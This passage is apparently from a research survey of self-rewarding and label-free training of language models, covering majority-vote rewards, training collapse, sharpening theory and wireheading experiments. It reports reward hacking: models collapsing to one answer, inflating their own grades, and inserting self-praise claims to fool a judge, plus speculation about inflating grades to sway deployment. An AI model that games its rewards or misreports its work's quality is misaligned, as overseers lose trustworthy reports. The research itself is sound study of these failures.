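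Song and colleagues found a pattern much closer to the second case. They ran the loop on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The models' answers also became less varied. The models became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts.

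They then changed the judge to find out why variety was falling. When a fixed 72-billion-parameter model judged the 7-billion-parameter model's answers in every round, variety fell in the same way. When they instead checked the answers against known correct ones, variety did not fall. The loss therefore came from wrong answers that the judge accepted and did not require the judge to change, so it was ordinary degradation. The fixed judge was a stronger model, not a frozen copy of the small one, but a weaker frozen judge would presumably accept more wrong answers.

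The size of the gap depends heavily on the task:

- **Trivia questions:** The gap was below 1 point for all the Qwen-2 models, even the 72-billion-parameter one, which answered 41% of the questions correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either.
- **Sudoku:** On puzzles with a four-by-four grid, the largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8%, and filtering added 17 points. The smaller ones gained almost nothing, although checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in.
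- **School mathematics:** Most medium-sized and large models had gaps of a few points when they reasoned before giving a verdict.

Llama 2 70B, the base of the first self-rewarding model, had a gap of 3.4 to 5.7 points on GSM8K, depending on the judging method, so it could recognise correct solutions somewhat better than it could produce them. The weak gains in mathematics are therefore more plausibly due to the choice of prompts and rubric than to a complete inability to judge.

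Another finding is that a fixed judge becomes less useful as the model writing the answers gets stronger, because the remaining errors are harder to spot. This is a reason to let the judge improve as well. Some models also gained more from the first round than the gap allowed, because training had taught them to put the answer in the format that the benchmark expected. A higher benchmark score after self-training therefore does not always mean better reasoning.

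### Judging mathematics one step at a time

A single step of a solution may be easier to judge than the whole. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the model write six candidates for the next step and compare them in pairs. The best and worst candidates became a DPO pair, and the solution continued from the best one. In a small test with GPT-4o as the judge, its comparisons of steps agreed with people 88% of the time, while its scores for whole solutions agreed 32% of the time.

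The seed data for judging came from outside the loop. The researchers trained a separate model on PRM800K, a dataset with human labels for individual steps, and kept only the choices that matched those of OpenAI's o1. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that many methods in this family still depend on supervised starting data, human prompts or human-designed judging formats.

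The loop ran for three rounds after this initial training. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 51.3% to 55.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 55.9% to 60.6% for a 72-billion-parameter one. With ordinary self-rewarding, the smaller model rose from 51.9% to 53.1% and the larger one fell from 57.1% to 55.8%.

Much of this contrast comes from two small benchmarks, with 30 and 40 problems. On the other four, the larger model gained 1.3 points with step-by-step judging and 0.2 points with ordinary self-rewarding. The smaller model gained 2.6 and 0.9 points, respectively. Step-by-step judging still did better, but the apparent decline under ordinary self-rewarding was due to about three problems.

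Training the models on mathematics hardly changed their accuracy as judges. On 500 fixed test pairs, the smaller model's accuracy went from 92.8% to 92.2%, and the larger model's was 95.6% both before and after training. The larger model began to write fewer but longer steps, so its solutions on one of the main benchmarks grew by only about 4% in length.

### Discounting labels that change between versions

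*CREAM* (2024) deals with unstable judging by having both the current and previous versions of the model rank the candidate answers. The less the two rankings agree, the more the training loss softens the preference labels, so the model learns less from preferences that may not last.

The method usually rewards an answer according to how much training has raised the model's own probability of producing it, but the researchers also tested self-rewarding with a prompted judge. They ran all three versions of the loop on a Llama-3 model.

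| Loop | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding with a prompted judge | 80.2 | 77.6 | 77.2 |
| Self-rewarding with likelihood scores | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 |
| CREAM | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 |

*Average accuracy in per cent, calculated from five benchmarks in reasoning, knowledge and mathematics.*

With the prompted judge, 2.6 of the 3.1 points lost were lost in the first round, when version 1 was still the judge. A frozen judge would have caused the same drop, so it is ordinary degradation. Embedded failure could account for at most the remaining 0.5 points.

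CREAM's steady gains do not prove that drift was the problem in the other two loops. Successive versions will also disagree about answers of nearly equal quality, and softening those labels would reduce noise even if the judge were not getting worse. Comparing versions also cannot detect an error that both of them make.

### A model that organises, works and judges

By October 2026, researchers had extended the loop from single answers to long research tasks. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) used one model, Qwen3.6-27B, to carry out the tasks, judge the results and decide how several copies of itself should divide the work.

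Each cycle begins with the weights fixed. The model writes a workflow, a text that gives each copy of the model a role and says what it must report and when. The model runs the workflow, compares the result with the best one so far, and uses its own feedback to write another workflow. Once it has found a good workflow for a task, it runs that workflow 18 times, ranks the results by comparing them in pairs, and trains on the top 15 runs. The researchers remove the workflow from the prompt before training so the model learns to organise the work without instructions.

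The first cycle used 119 runs on eight tasks in finance, pharmacy and robotics, with no examples of judging. The judge's agreement with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 still rose from 73% to 91%, and to 93% after the second cycle. Yuan and colleagues reported the same transfer to judging, but the effect here is much larger. Agreement with outside models is weaker evidence than agreement with human rankings or known answers, because the outside models could share a bias with the judge.

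On three tasks not used in training, the outside models preferred the twice-trained model's work to the original model's in 69.9% of verdicts, up from 53.9% after one cycle. Scores rose on four public research benchmarks but fell on two public coding benchmarks that run tests, from 37.5% to 35.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 62.6% to 61.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Both declines slightly exceed the standard deviation across the original model's three trials.

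Much of the improvement in research came from the model finishing its work more often. On MLR-Bench, which asks for a complete machine-learning paper, the average score rose from 1.58 to 2.40 out of 10. Missing papers scored zero, and the original model delivered 31 papers in 60 attempts while the final one delivered 50. The average score among delivered papers fell from 3.07 to 2.88, although the two sets covered different mixes of tasks.

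As with the first self-rewarding model, only the last round of training used a judge that earlier training had changed. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 as the judge during the search for workflows, while the model's weights were fixed. This sped up the search less than having GPT-5.5 both judge workflows and write new ones. They conclude that the ability to propose better workflows can limit the speed of progress more than the ability to judge them.

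## Majority votes and confidence as rewards: fixed and moving labels compared

None of the self-rewarding experiments compared the changing judge with a frozen copy of itself. That comparison is easier when the judge is a majority vote, in which a model answers the same question many times and the most common final answer becomes the label. Researchers can repeat the vote as the model changes, or hold it once and store the result. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) did both in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*

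### Self-Rewarded Training

Self-Rewarded Training (SRT) needs questions whose final answers a program can compare, such as numbers, but it doesn't need the correct answers. At each training step, the model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 questions. A program extracts the final answers, and the most common answer to each question becomes its pseudo-label. Each solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise, and reinforcement learning updates the model. The updated model then votes on the next 16 questions, so the judge changes at every step instead of once per round.

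If 14 of the 32 solutions reach 60, 10 reach 375 and the other 8 are spread over different answers, the 14 get a reward of 1 and the other 18 get 0, whatever the true answer is. The method relies on the most common answer being right more often than a single attempt, which is one form of the generation-verification gap.

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on three sets of problems in turn: 12,000 from the MATH collection; 919 from past papers of AIME, an American competition; and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection drawn mostly from a competition training site. The researchers measured accuracy on separate competition problems and compared each run with one that rewarded correct answers.

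Early in training, SRT improved about as fast as the run with true answers. At its peak, it had roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on all three training sets. This peak matched the best result from true answers with MATH and AIME, but reached only about 75% of the true-answer run's final level with DAPO.

The DAPO run peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then got worse, while the run with true answers kept improving. As accuracy fell, the agreement reward suddenly rose and the model moved sharply away from its starting probabilities. By step 1,200, it responded to every question with a few incoherent tokens and the final answer 1. All 32 attempts agreed, so they earned full reward. Training for more than two passes through MATH led to a similar collapse, and a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

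### The same training with fixed labels

For the comparison run, Shafayat and colleagues stored the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority-vote answers to the training questions before training began, then trained the model against them. Training stayed stable, and accuracy was comparable to SRT's. Updating the labels brought little benefit, which counts against the idea that a judge must improve along with the model.

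Giving the same answer to every question earns very different rewards under fixed and moving labels. Suppose 60% of the original model's attempts agree with the most common answer, and the stored label is 1 for 2% of the questions.

| Behaviour | Reward with moving labels | Reward with stored labels |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts each question as the original model does | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Answers 1 to every question | 1.00 | 0.02 |

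The uniform answer is the best possible strategy with moving labels, because it changes the labels to match, but it is close to the worst with stored labels. Regrading the new answers with the original labels, as in the fourth test, shows that the rise of 0.40 combines a loss of 0.58 from the answers and a gain of 0.98 from the change in the judge.

The program counts the votes before each update, so no single update rewards the model for changing a label, but repeated updates can still produce the collapse. On a hard question, 32 attempts may give nearly 30 different answers, so an answer that appears three times wins the vote. If the answer 1 wins on a few such questions, training makes it slightly more likely on others, where it may win the next vote. Stored labels stop this because the number of questions labelled 1 cannot grow. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the finding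 that the model collapsed sooner on the harder problems.

The collapse is an embedded failure by the definition used here, because it occurred with a moving judge but not when the starting judge, $J_0$, supplied all the labels. The stored labels came from the same model that began the loop, so this comparison is a cleaner test than replacing the judge with a different model.

The published comparison is still a narrow test. It used one 7-billion-parameter model and competition mathematics, where a program can extract a short final answer. Open-ended writing has no such answer to count, so a model would need some other way to make its attempts agree.

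Training with fixed labels can be stable, but it can also fail. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 questions once, calculated the majority rewards and made 1,024 updates on those same answers. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a match with a known answer.) Agreement reached 100%, and accuracy on three competition tests fell to zero. Because the labels never changed, this was ordinary degradation, though severe. The training answers never changed either, and reusing them so heavily may explain the damage. In SRT, the model writes new solutions at every step.

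### Sharpening on two prompts

Before any collapse, majority rewards increase the probability of answers the model already prefers. He and colleagues give the exact solution for one update under a KL penalty. If a share $p$ of the model's attempts currently reach the commonest answer, the optimal new share is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. In other words, the update multiplies the odds of the commonest answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the proportions among the other answers unchanged.

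In this example, $\beta = 1.44$, so each full update doubles the odds. On prompt A, the model gives the correct answer 60% of the time. On prompt B, it gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the correct answer 30% of the time and other wrong answers 20% of the time.

| Full updates | Correct on A | Correct on B | Average accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 45% | 0.55 |
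| 1 | 75% | 20% | 47.5% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 86% | 12% | 49% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 92% | 7% | 49.5% | 0.91 |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 50% | 1.00 |

On prompt A, the odds go from 3:2 to 3:1, then 6:1 and 12:1. On prompt B, the wrong answer gains in the same way, and the correct answer becomes less likely, as do the others. The reward almost doubles, while average accuracy rises by only 5 points. The 50% limit equals the accuracy of a majority vote before training, which was right on one of the two prompts.

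The average also obscures a drop in the chance of solving B at least once in eight attempts, from 94% before training to 42% after three updates.

In this example, fixed and moving labels produce identical training because the most common answer never changes on either prompt, so recounting the votes always gives the same label. Moving labels make a difference only where an update on one question helps to change the majority answer on another. Sharpening alone would bring the model to the accuracy of its original majority votes and keep it there, so the later drop in SRT's accuracy must involve labels that changed.

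Real training rarely makes a full update. SRT used a KL coefficient of 0.001, so reaching the optimum would multiply the odds by $e^{1000}$. The penalty therefore provides almost no protection, and the change is slow mainly because each step is small.

### What the theory covers

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define sharpening as any process that shifts a model toward responses with a higher self-reward, a score the model can calculate for its own text, such as its probability. A model may assign high probability to good responses that it rarely finds by sampling one token at a time. Search methods can look for these responses for each question, while self-training makes the model more likely to produce them directly. Sharpening helps only when the responses the model is most certain of are also the best ones. Huang and colleagues regard the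 success of earlier self-training methods as evidence that this is often so.

For majority votes, He and colleagues prove that the model ends up always giving the answer that was most common at the start, and that the probability of any other answer is eventually multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$ with each full update. They checked this by training on four problems separately, with 1,024 attempts per vote. The most common answer's share rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps. The proof assumes that the most common answer never changes. This assumption held in these checks, but it excludes SRT's collapse, in which the answer 1 has to win the vote on questions where it originally lost.

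*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader theoretical claim about repeated rounds of a DPO-style update in which the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current model, $r_t(y\mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. This reward differs from the written verdicts in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding models and from a vote, which counts final answers regardless of how the solution was worded.

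The theory measures the starting model by

$$\kappa_0 = \text{average over prompts of } \frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*\mid x)},$$

where $y^*$ is the model's own most probable answer. If that answer has a probability of 1% on every prompt, $\kappa_0$ is 100. Fu and colleagues first show that a single round can fail when $\kappa_0$ is large. In the worst case, the share of prompts on which the new model still gives its top answer a probability of one half or less is at least about

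$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training can choose from. For $T$ rounds, they bound the share of prompts on which the top answer's probability is at most $1-\delta$. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it is no more than

$$\frac{F + S_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{with } F = c^{-1/2} \text{ and } S_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{cn}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

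Here $c$ is the lowest probability that any version gives to its top answer on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and the runner-up. As the number of rounds grows, $F$ stays fixed, while $S_T$, which represents the effect of the starting model, shrinks exponentially. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model.

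However, extra rounds can at most halve the bound. Because $c$ covers all versions, including the starting model, $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$, so $S_T$ never starts out larger than $F$. With $n = 10{,}000$, $c = 0.01$ and $\kappa_0 = 100$, the sum $F + S_T$ falls from 20 after one round to 13 after two and 10.9 after three, and can never go below 10.

More importantly, both bounds concern the model's confidence in its own top answer, not whether that answer is correct. A model that was certain of the same short answer to every prompt would satisfy the second bound perfectly. The theory gives conditions under which a model becomes confident, but the model improves only if its more confident answers are also better.

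### How far label-free rewards scale

He and colleagues tested that condition by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five label-free rewards. One was the majority vote, and the other four measured confidence from the model's token probabilities. All five runs improved at first and then declined. The majority-vote run initially improved as fast as training on true answers. They also varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of attempts. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

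The rewards failed in different ways:

- **Probability of the whole answer:** Answers became too short, because every extra token lowers the product. At 0.9 per token, 10 tokens have a probability of 35%, while 100 tokens have a probability of 0.003%.
- **Average uncertainty per token:** Two versions of this reward led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict and lowers the average.
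- **Majority vote and self-certainty:** These declined more slowly. Self-certainty measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform.

The short and repetitive answers would also score well if a frozen copy of the starting model calculated the probabilities, because that model also assigns high probability to short or repetitive text. These two failures may be mostly ordinary degradation. Testing this would require a fixed-label run like SRT's.

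Sharpening also appeared when the researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. In the other three, it changed whether the model's most likely answer was correct.

Training by majority vote stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the model reward-hacked. He et al. suggest that a small set lets the model memorise individual answers without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had moved twice as far from its starting probabilities as the one trained on 32.

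They then chose 32 problems on which almost all the initial majority votes were wrong. After 100 steps every label was wrong, yet accuracy on separate competition problems still improved, so correct labels can't explain the gain. They cite one possible explanation from earlier work, that early training mostly teaches the model to put its answers in the expected format. Some of SRT's early improvement may also come from learning the format, so the votes may not have been as informative as true answers, even though SRT at first matched a run trained on them.

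The time until collapse varies widely between models. He et al. measure it with the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the true ones. Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, it ranged from 14 to 195 steps under deliberately aggressive settings. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from training on true answers, so the researchers propose using this measure to choose a model for such training. Measuring it took 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full runs, although seven models is a small sample.

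One label-free reward did not collapse. In Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression that equals a target number, Qwen3 models judged their own expressions using a written prompt. Reward accuracy fell around step 200 as the model exploited the judge, but it then recovered, and true performance kept rising. Although He and colleagues class this as an external reward because the arithmetic is simple to check, this report counts it as a moving judge because the verdicts came from the model being trained. The judge remained useful on this task, where checking an expression is much easier than finding one, but the 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of the two judging prompts.

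### Rewarding confident mistakes

A majority vote does the most damage when the model is confident and wrong. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measure the problem in three ways. Let $r_i$ be the reward that attempt $i$ receives, $r_i^\star$ the reward it would get from a known answer, and $\tilde r_i$ the reward that the model would give it using only its own votes. For $G$ attempts,

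$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i |r_i - r_i^\star|, \qquad \rho_{\text{selfbias}} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_i |r_i - \tilde r_i|,$$

$$\rho_{\text{symbias}} = \frac{\text{under-reward}}{\text{over-reward}} - \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

The first is the size of the error. The second measures how closely the reward follows the model's own judgment, and is always 1 for plain majority voting. The third compares the ratio of two kinds of error, too little reward for correct attempts and too much for wrong ones, with the ratio expected if errors were random and the model's accuracy were $a$. A negative value means the errors lean towards over-reward.

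In their experiments with majority votes, noise grew during training and the errors moved towards over-reward. The same happens in the two-prompt example, where noise over both prompts together rises from 0.40 to 0.48 after three updates and the third measure goes from −0.22 to −0.90. No label has changed, and average accuracy has gone up slightly. Growing noise and over-reward therefore do not by themselves show that the judge has become worse.

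Tan and colleagues studied the three factors separately by corrupting true rewards on 375,000 synthetic arithmetic problems. More noise slowed learning and eventually caused collapse. At the same level of noise, over-reward did more damage than under-reward, and errors tied to the model's current answers did more damage than independent errors. The last result resembles that of the second test, and neither separates the effect of shared blind spots from the effect of changes in the judge.

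In another experiment, the researchers used majority votes but corrected some of the rewards. Without corrections, final accuracy was 57.6%. Correcting half of the over-rewards raised it to 83.1%, and correcting all of them to 96.0%. Correcting every under-reward raised it to only 74.8%.

Their remedy, reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), has three parts. Two copies of the model train on different questions and pool their votes, so that a mistake made by only one copy is less likely to win. The reward mixes the all-or-nothing result of the vote with each answer's share of the votes, and gives the all-or-nothing result more weight when the copies are confident. On prompt B, an equal mix would give the common wrong answer 0.75 and the correct one 0.15, instead of 1 and 0. Finally, when confidence is low, the method trains on fewer of the attempts that reached the winning answer.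 After training, the researchers merge the copies into one model.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DAPO and tested on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of reward | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Prompted judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Co-rewarding, the best earlier label-free method tested | 35.3% | 51.2% |
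| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Every label-free reward lowered the share of problems solved at least once, as expected from sharpening. The effect was much larger for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the synthetic arithmetic problems. Majority voting raised its average accuracy from 41.5% to 57.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 89.2% to 60.2%. After training, its attempts at a given problem nearly always all succeeded or all failed. RLER with four copies reached 71.5% average accuracy, far below the 93.2% reached by training with true answers, so the near-match on the competition benchmarks does not hold everywhere.

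These comparisons show that a judge less closely tied to one model works better than that model's own votes. But both copies in RLER keep changing, so the results do not show whether stored votes from the original model would have worked as well.

### Early stopping and easier prompts

Shafayat and colleagues also tried two simpler ways to avoid the collapse. The first was to stop training early. They set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and kept the version of the model that scored best on them. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the test sets, so this small set was enough to find a good stopping point. Stopping there preserved the gains but did not allow the loop to continue.

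The second approach was to train on only the easiest third of DAPO. Difficulty was measured either by the original model's true accuracy or by how often its attempts agreed, which requires no known answers. With either measure, the model had not collapsed after three passes through the data, and it was about as accurate as a model trained on all of DAPO with true answers. Qwen3-14B-Base also remained stable when trained on the same problems.

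Easy prompts probably help because their votes are lopsided. An answer with 28 votes out of 32 is hard to overturn, so moving labels behave much like fixed ones. The average reward also climbed quickly to about 0.9, after which the model had little to gain from further agreement. The researchers note that longer training could still lead to collapse.

### When the model also writes the questions

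Some loops are designed to produce difficult questions instead. In *R-Zero* (2025), one model, the Challenger, writes questions and another, the Solver, learns from majority votes on its own answers. The Challenger gets the highest reward when about half of the Solver's attempts give the same answer. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) describes the two models as taking turns, with one frozen while the other trains. The aim is to keep the questions challenging as the Solver improves, but a majority answer that only half the attempts share is more likely to be wrong.

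*AERO* (2026) measured the accuracy of majority votes in a similar loop, where a model generates increasingly hard questions for itself. By the fifth and final round, only 35% of the majority labels were correct. AERO's own labelling method, which has the model correct its answers independently, also became less accurate but remained much more accurate than the votes. *AERO* attributes both declines to the harder questions. If that is right, a frozen judge would have become less accurate too, and the declines are not evidence of embedded failure.

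Label accuracy can rise even as the problems get harder. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) combines some labelled problems with a larger unlabelled set. Over three rounds, its method selected increasingly difficult problems, yet agreement and label accuracy rose. The unlabelled problems came from an existing set, so the model could not make them too hard for itself to answer. To tell whether a drop in label accuracy in a loop like R-Zero comes from a worse judge or from harder questions, researchers would need to run the third test on each version of the Solver.

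## Letting a model set its own grade: the wireheading experiments

In the majority-vote loops, a model could raise its reward only by making its attempts agree. Africa and Ting tested a more direct arrangement, in which the model writes an answer, grades it, and receives that grade as its reward.

### Why the top grade wins

Their theorem concerns an agent that acts step by step without seeing the full state of the world. The designer cares about an intended reward, which depends on the true state, but the agent receives an implemented reward, which depends only on an observation such as a reported score. The agent wireheads when it changes the score directly instead of doing honest work, which affects the score only by changing the state.

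With rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem makes three assumptions:

- Some action $a_w$ always brings an expected observed reward of 1.
- No honest action brings an expected reward above $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1.
- The action $a_w$ is available in every state.

Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks each later reward. Then, for every state and every honest action,

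$$Q^*(s,a_w) - Q^*(s,a) \;\ge\; 1 - r_{\text{task}} \;>\; 0,$$

so the optimal policy always takes $a_w$.

The proof compares wireheading from the start with taking an honest first step. Repeating $a_w$ forever earns $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, and no policy can earn more. An honest first step earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$, and all later steps together add at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Wireheading from the start therefore earns at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ more. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $r_{\text{task}} = 0.2$, it earns 10, while one honest step followed by wireheading earns at most 9.2.

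When a language model grades itself, an action is a pair $(y, g)$ of an answer and a grade, and the reward is $g$. Every pair with $g = 1$ is optimal, whether or not the answer is correct. The theorem therefore predicts inflated grades but not necessarily bad answers. It also does not show that a training algorithm would find an optimal policy.

### Three uses of a self-grade

Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They measured summary accuracy with ROUGE, which counts overlap with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

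| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Outside measure of accuracy |
| Honest | Yes | Outside measure of accuracy |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same prompts, so they differ only in whether the grade sets the reward. In both, the training algorithm updates the answer and the grade together, in the direction

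$$(r - b)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi_\theta(g \mid x, y)\big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $b$ is a running average of past rewards, and each $\nabla$ term is the change in the weights that makes the answer or the grade more likely. Suppose $b$ is 0.6 and the model gives a wrong answer the top grade. In the Selfgrade condition, $r - b$ is $+0.4$, so both the wrong answer and the top grade become more likely. In the Honest condition, the reward doesn't depend on the grade, so for any answer the updates towards different grades cancel out on average.

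### Inflated grades and worse summaries

On summarization, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy fell to about 0.05. With an outside reward, accuracy was about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition.

Inflation also rises when answers get worse, so higher grades explain only part of the 0.37 gap between the two conditions. If accuracy in the Honest condition was also about 0.20, the average grade there was about 0.75. Roughly 0.2 of the gap would then come from higher grades and 0.15 from worse summaries. The Honest condition's inflation of 0.55 is hard to interpret as overconfidence, because a good summary can get a low ROUGE score if its wording differs from the reference. The drop in accuracy from 0.20 to 0.05 is clearer evidence of damage.

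The effects were milder on the other tasks. On sentiment, inflation in the Selfgrade condition was about 0.20. On arithmetic, Llama mostly stopped doing the task, but Mistral still reached an accuracy of 0.75 while inflating its grades. In the Honest condition, inflation on both tasks was close to zero or negative.

Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks encourage wireheading because honest work offers a less certain reward. But part of the difference between tasks is a ceiling effect. Grades stop at 1, so a model with 75% accuracy can inflate its grade by at most 0.25, while one with 5% accuracy can inflate it by up to 0.95.

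Mistral's result also shows that a model can learn something from its own grades before they saturate. While grades still vary and correct answers tend to get higher ones, training on the grades favours correct answers. Once every grade is 1, the running average approaches 1 too, so $r - b$ approaches zero and the model stops learning.

A reader of the forum post about the paper, also titled *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, noticed that Llama's arithmetic accuracy rose near the end and asked what would happen after 600 rounds. One of the researchers replied that the rise was within wide error bands, and that they expected the training signal for the grade to vanish once the grade saturated but did not know how any remaining signal would affect the answers.

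The same reader doubted that the result would carry over to much larger models. They wanted to see the experiment run with a reasoning model of more than 100 billion parameters, but thought it would be harder to set up. Africa and Ting write in the paper that larger models might resist grade inflation or might exploit it more subtly.

### The missing frozen grader

None of the three conditions tests a frozen judge. The Honest condition replaces the self-grade with an outside measure, which changes both the source of the reward and whether training can alter it. A fourth condition could have had an unchanged copy of the starting model grade the answers.

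A frozen copy cannot learn to write the top grade after every answer, so that part of the failure is almost built into the setup. But the copy would start with the same faults, which the model could learn to exploit. Without the fourth condition, it is unclear how much of the fall in summary quality would have happened anyway.

The forum reader also noted that if people judge summaries partly by taste, a model that grades its own summaries will adapt to its own taste instead of theirs. The researcher agreed, and added that in this case there may be no sound underlying reward to recover. A frozen copy would have the same taste, so this would be ordinary degradation.

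The reader also asked what would happen if Llama and Mistral graded each other. The researcher predicted that grades would inflate there too, because each model's signal would pass through the other and come back, but thought that showing this would require harder tasks.

### A trained grade that stays honest

Training a model's grade does not have to inflate it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains a model to state its confidence $q$ in an answer, but scores that confidence against the true answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward as

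$$c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model is right 20% of the time. If it always states a confidence of 1, its average reward is $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$. If it states 0.2, the average penalty is only 0.16 and the average reward is 0.04, the best it can do at that accuracy.

When the model reports its confidence honestly, its average reward is the square of its accuracy, so better answers also raise the reward. The known answer removes the model's incentive to inflate its grade, though training still changes how it grades itself.

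### Training only the answers

The self-rewarding models of Yuan and colleagues have no such outside check on each grade, but they don't reward the grade either. The model judges its answers in a separate step, and the grades only determine which answers form a DPO pair. For each pair, the update points in the direction

$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x),$$

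where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Unlike the update in Africa and Ting's experiment, this has no term for the grade.

Inflating the scores would not help the model in this loop, because only their order matters and tied answers produce no pair. No grade brings the maximum reward, so the theorem does not apply.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* is an intermediate case, since the model compares its own verdicts and is trained on those comparisons. The judge's grades became inflated, but its rankings did not get much worse when checked against GPT-4's. The researchers had the judge pick the best and worst of a fixed model's answers, then asked GPT-4 to compare the two. Leaving out ties, the judges agreed on 73.5% of pairs before the loop and 72.3% after two rounds of judge training.

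### Indirect routes to a higher grade

If a model's grade of its own work isn't used to update it, training no longer directly rewards inflating that grade. The model can still become a more generous judge, either because training changes the same weights it uses to grade or because a developer picks whichever version scores itself highest.

A model can also influence its grade by making claims about the answer's quality in the answer itself. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on science questions, with a separate model judging the answers against written criteria. One model had first learned to copy answers written by a larger model that could see the criteria. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for phrases about meeting the criteria or being correct flagged 75.2% of its answers. One answer received full marks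 after stating that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the criteria.

The researchers then told the same judge to regrade the flagged answers and give no credit for such claims alone. The model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A second model had first trained on its own answers, with the larger model guiding each token. The search flagged only 1.7% of this model's answers, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. The risk therefore depended on the earlier training as well as the judge.

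Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, produced the effect deliberately. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for answers that contained self-praise. The total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. On a health benchmark, the model's score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, while a model trained without the bonus reached 47.4.

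On a set of instruction-following tasks, the model began exploiting the bonus for self-praise around step 478, compared with step 116 for a bonus for particular words. A short training run could therefore miss this kind of reward hacking. Early in training, self-praise was less common in good answers than in poor ones, so training for good answers may initially have discouraged it.

Both studies used separate judge models that training did not change, so these failures are ordinary degradation. A self-judging loop could have the same problem, even if it never trains on a verdict.

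More speculatively, Africa and Ting suggest that a model that understands how people use its grades might inflate them to influence whether it is deployed or which data trains its successor, even if the grades never affect its reward. Their experiment does not test this. In the forum post, they say that self-evaluation is not a huge concern now because developers usually curate the data before training on it. They expect more risk from continuous training without supervision.

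### Tampering without the theorem's incentive

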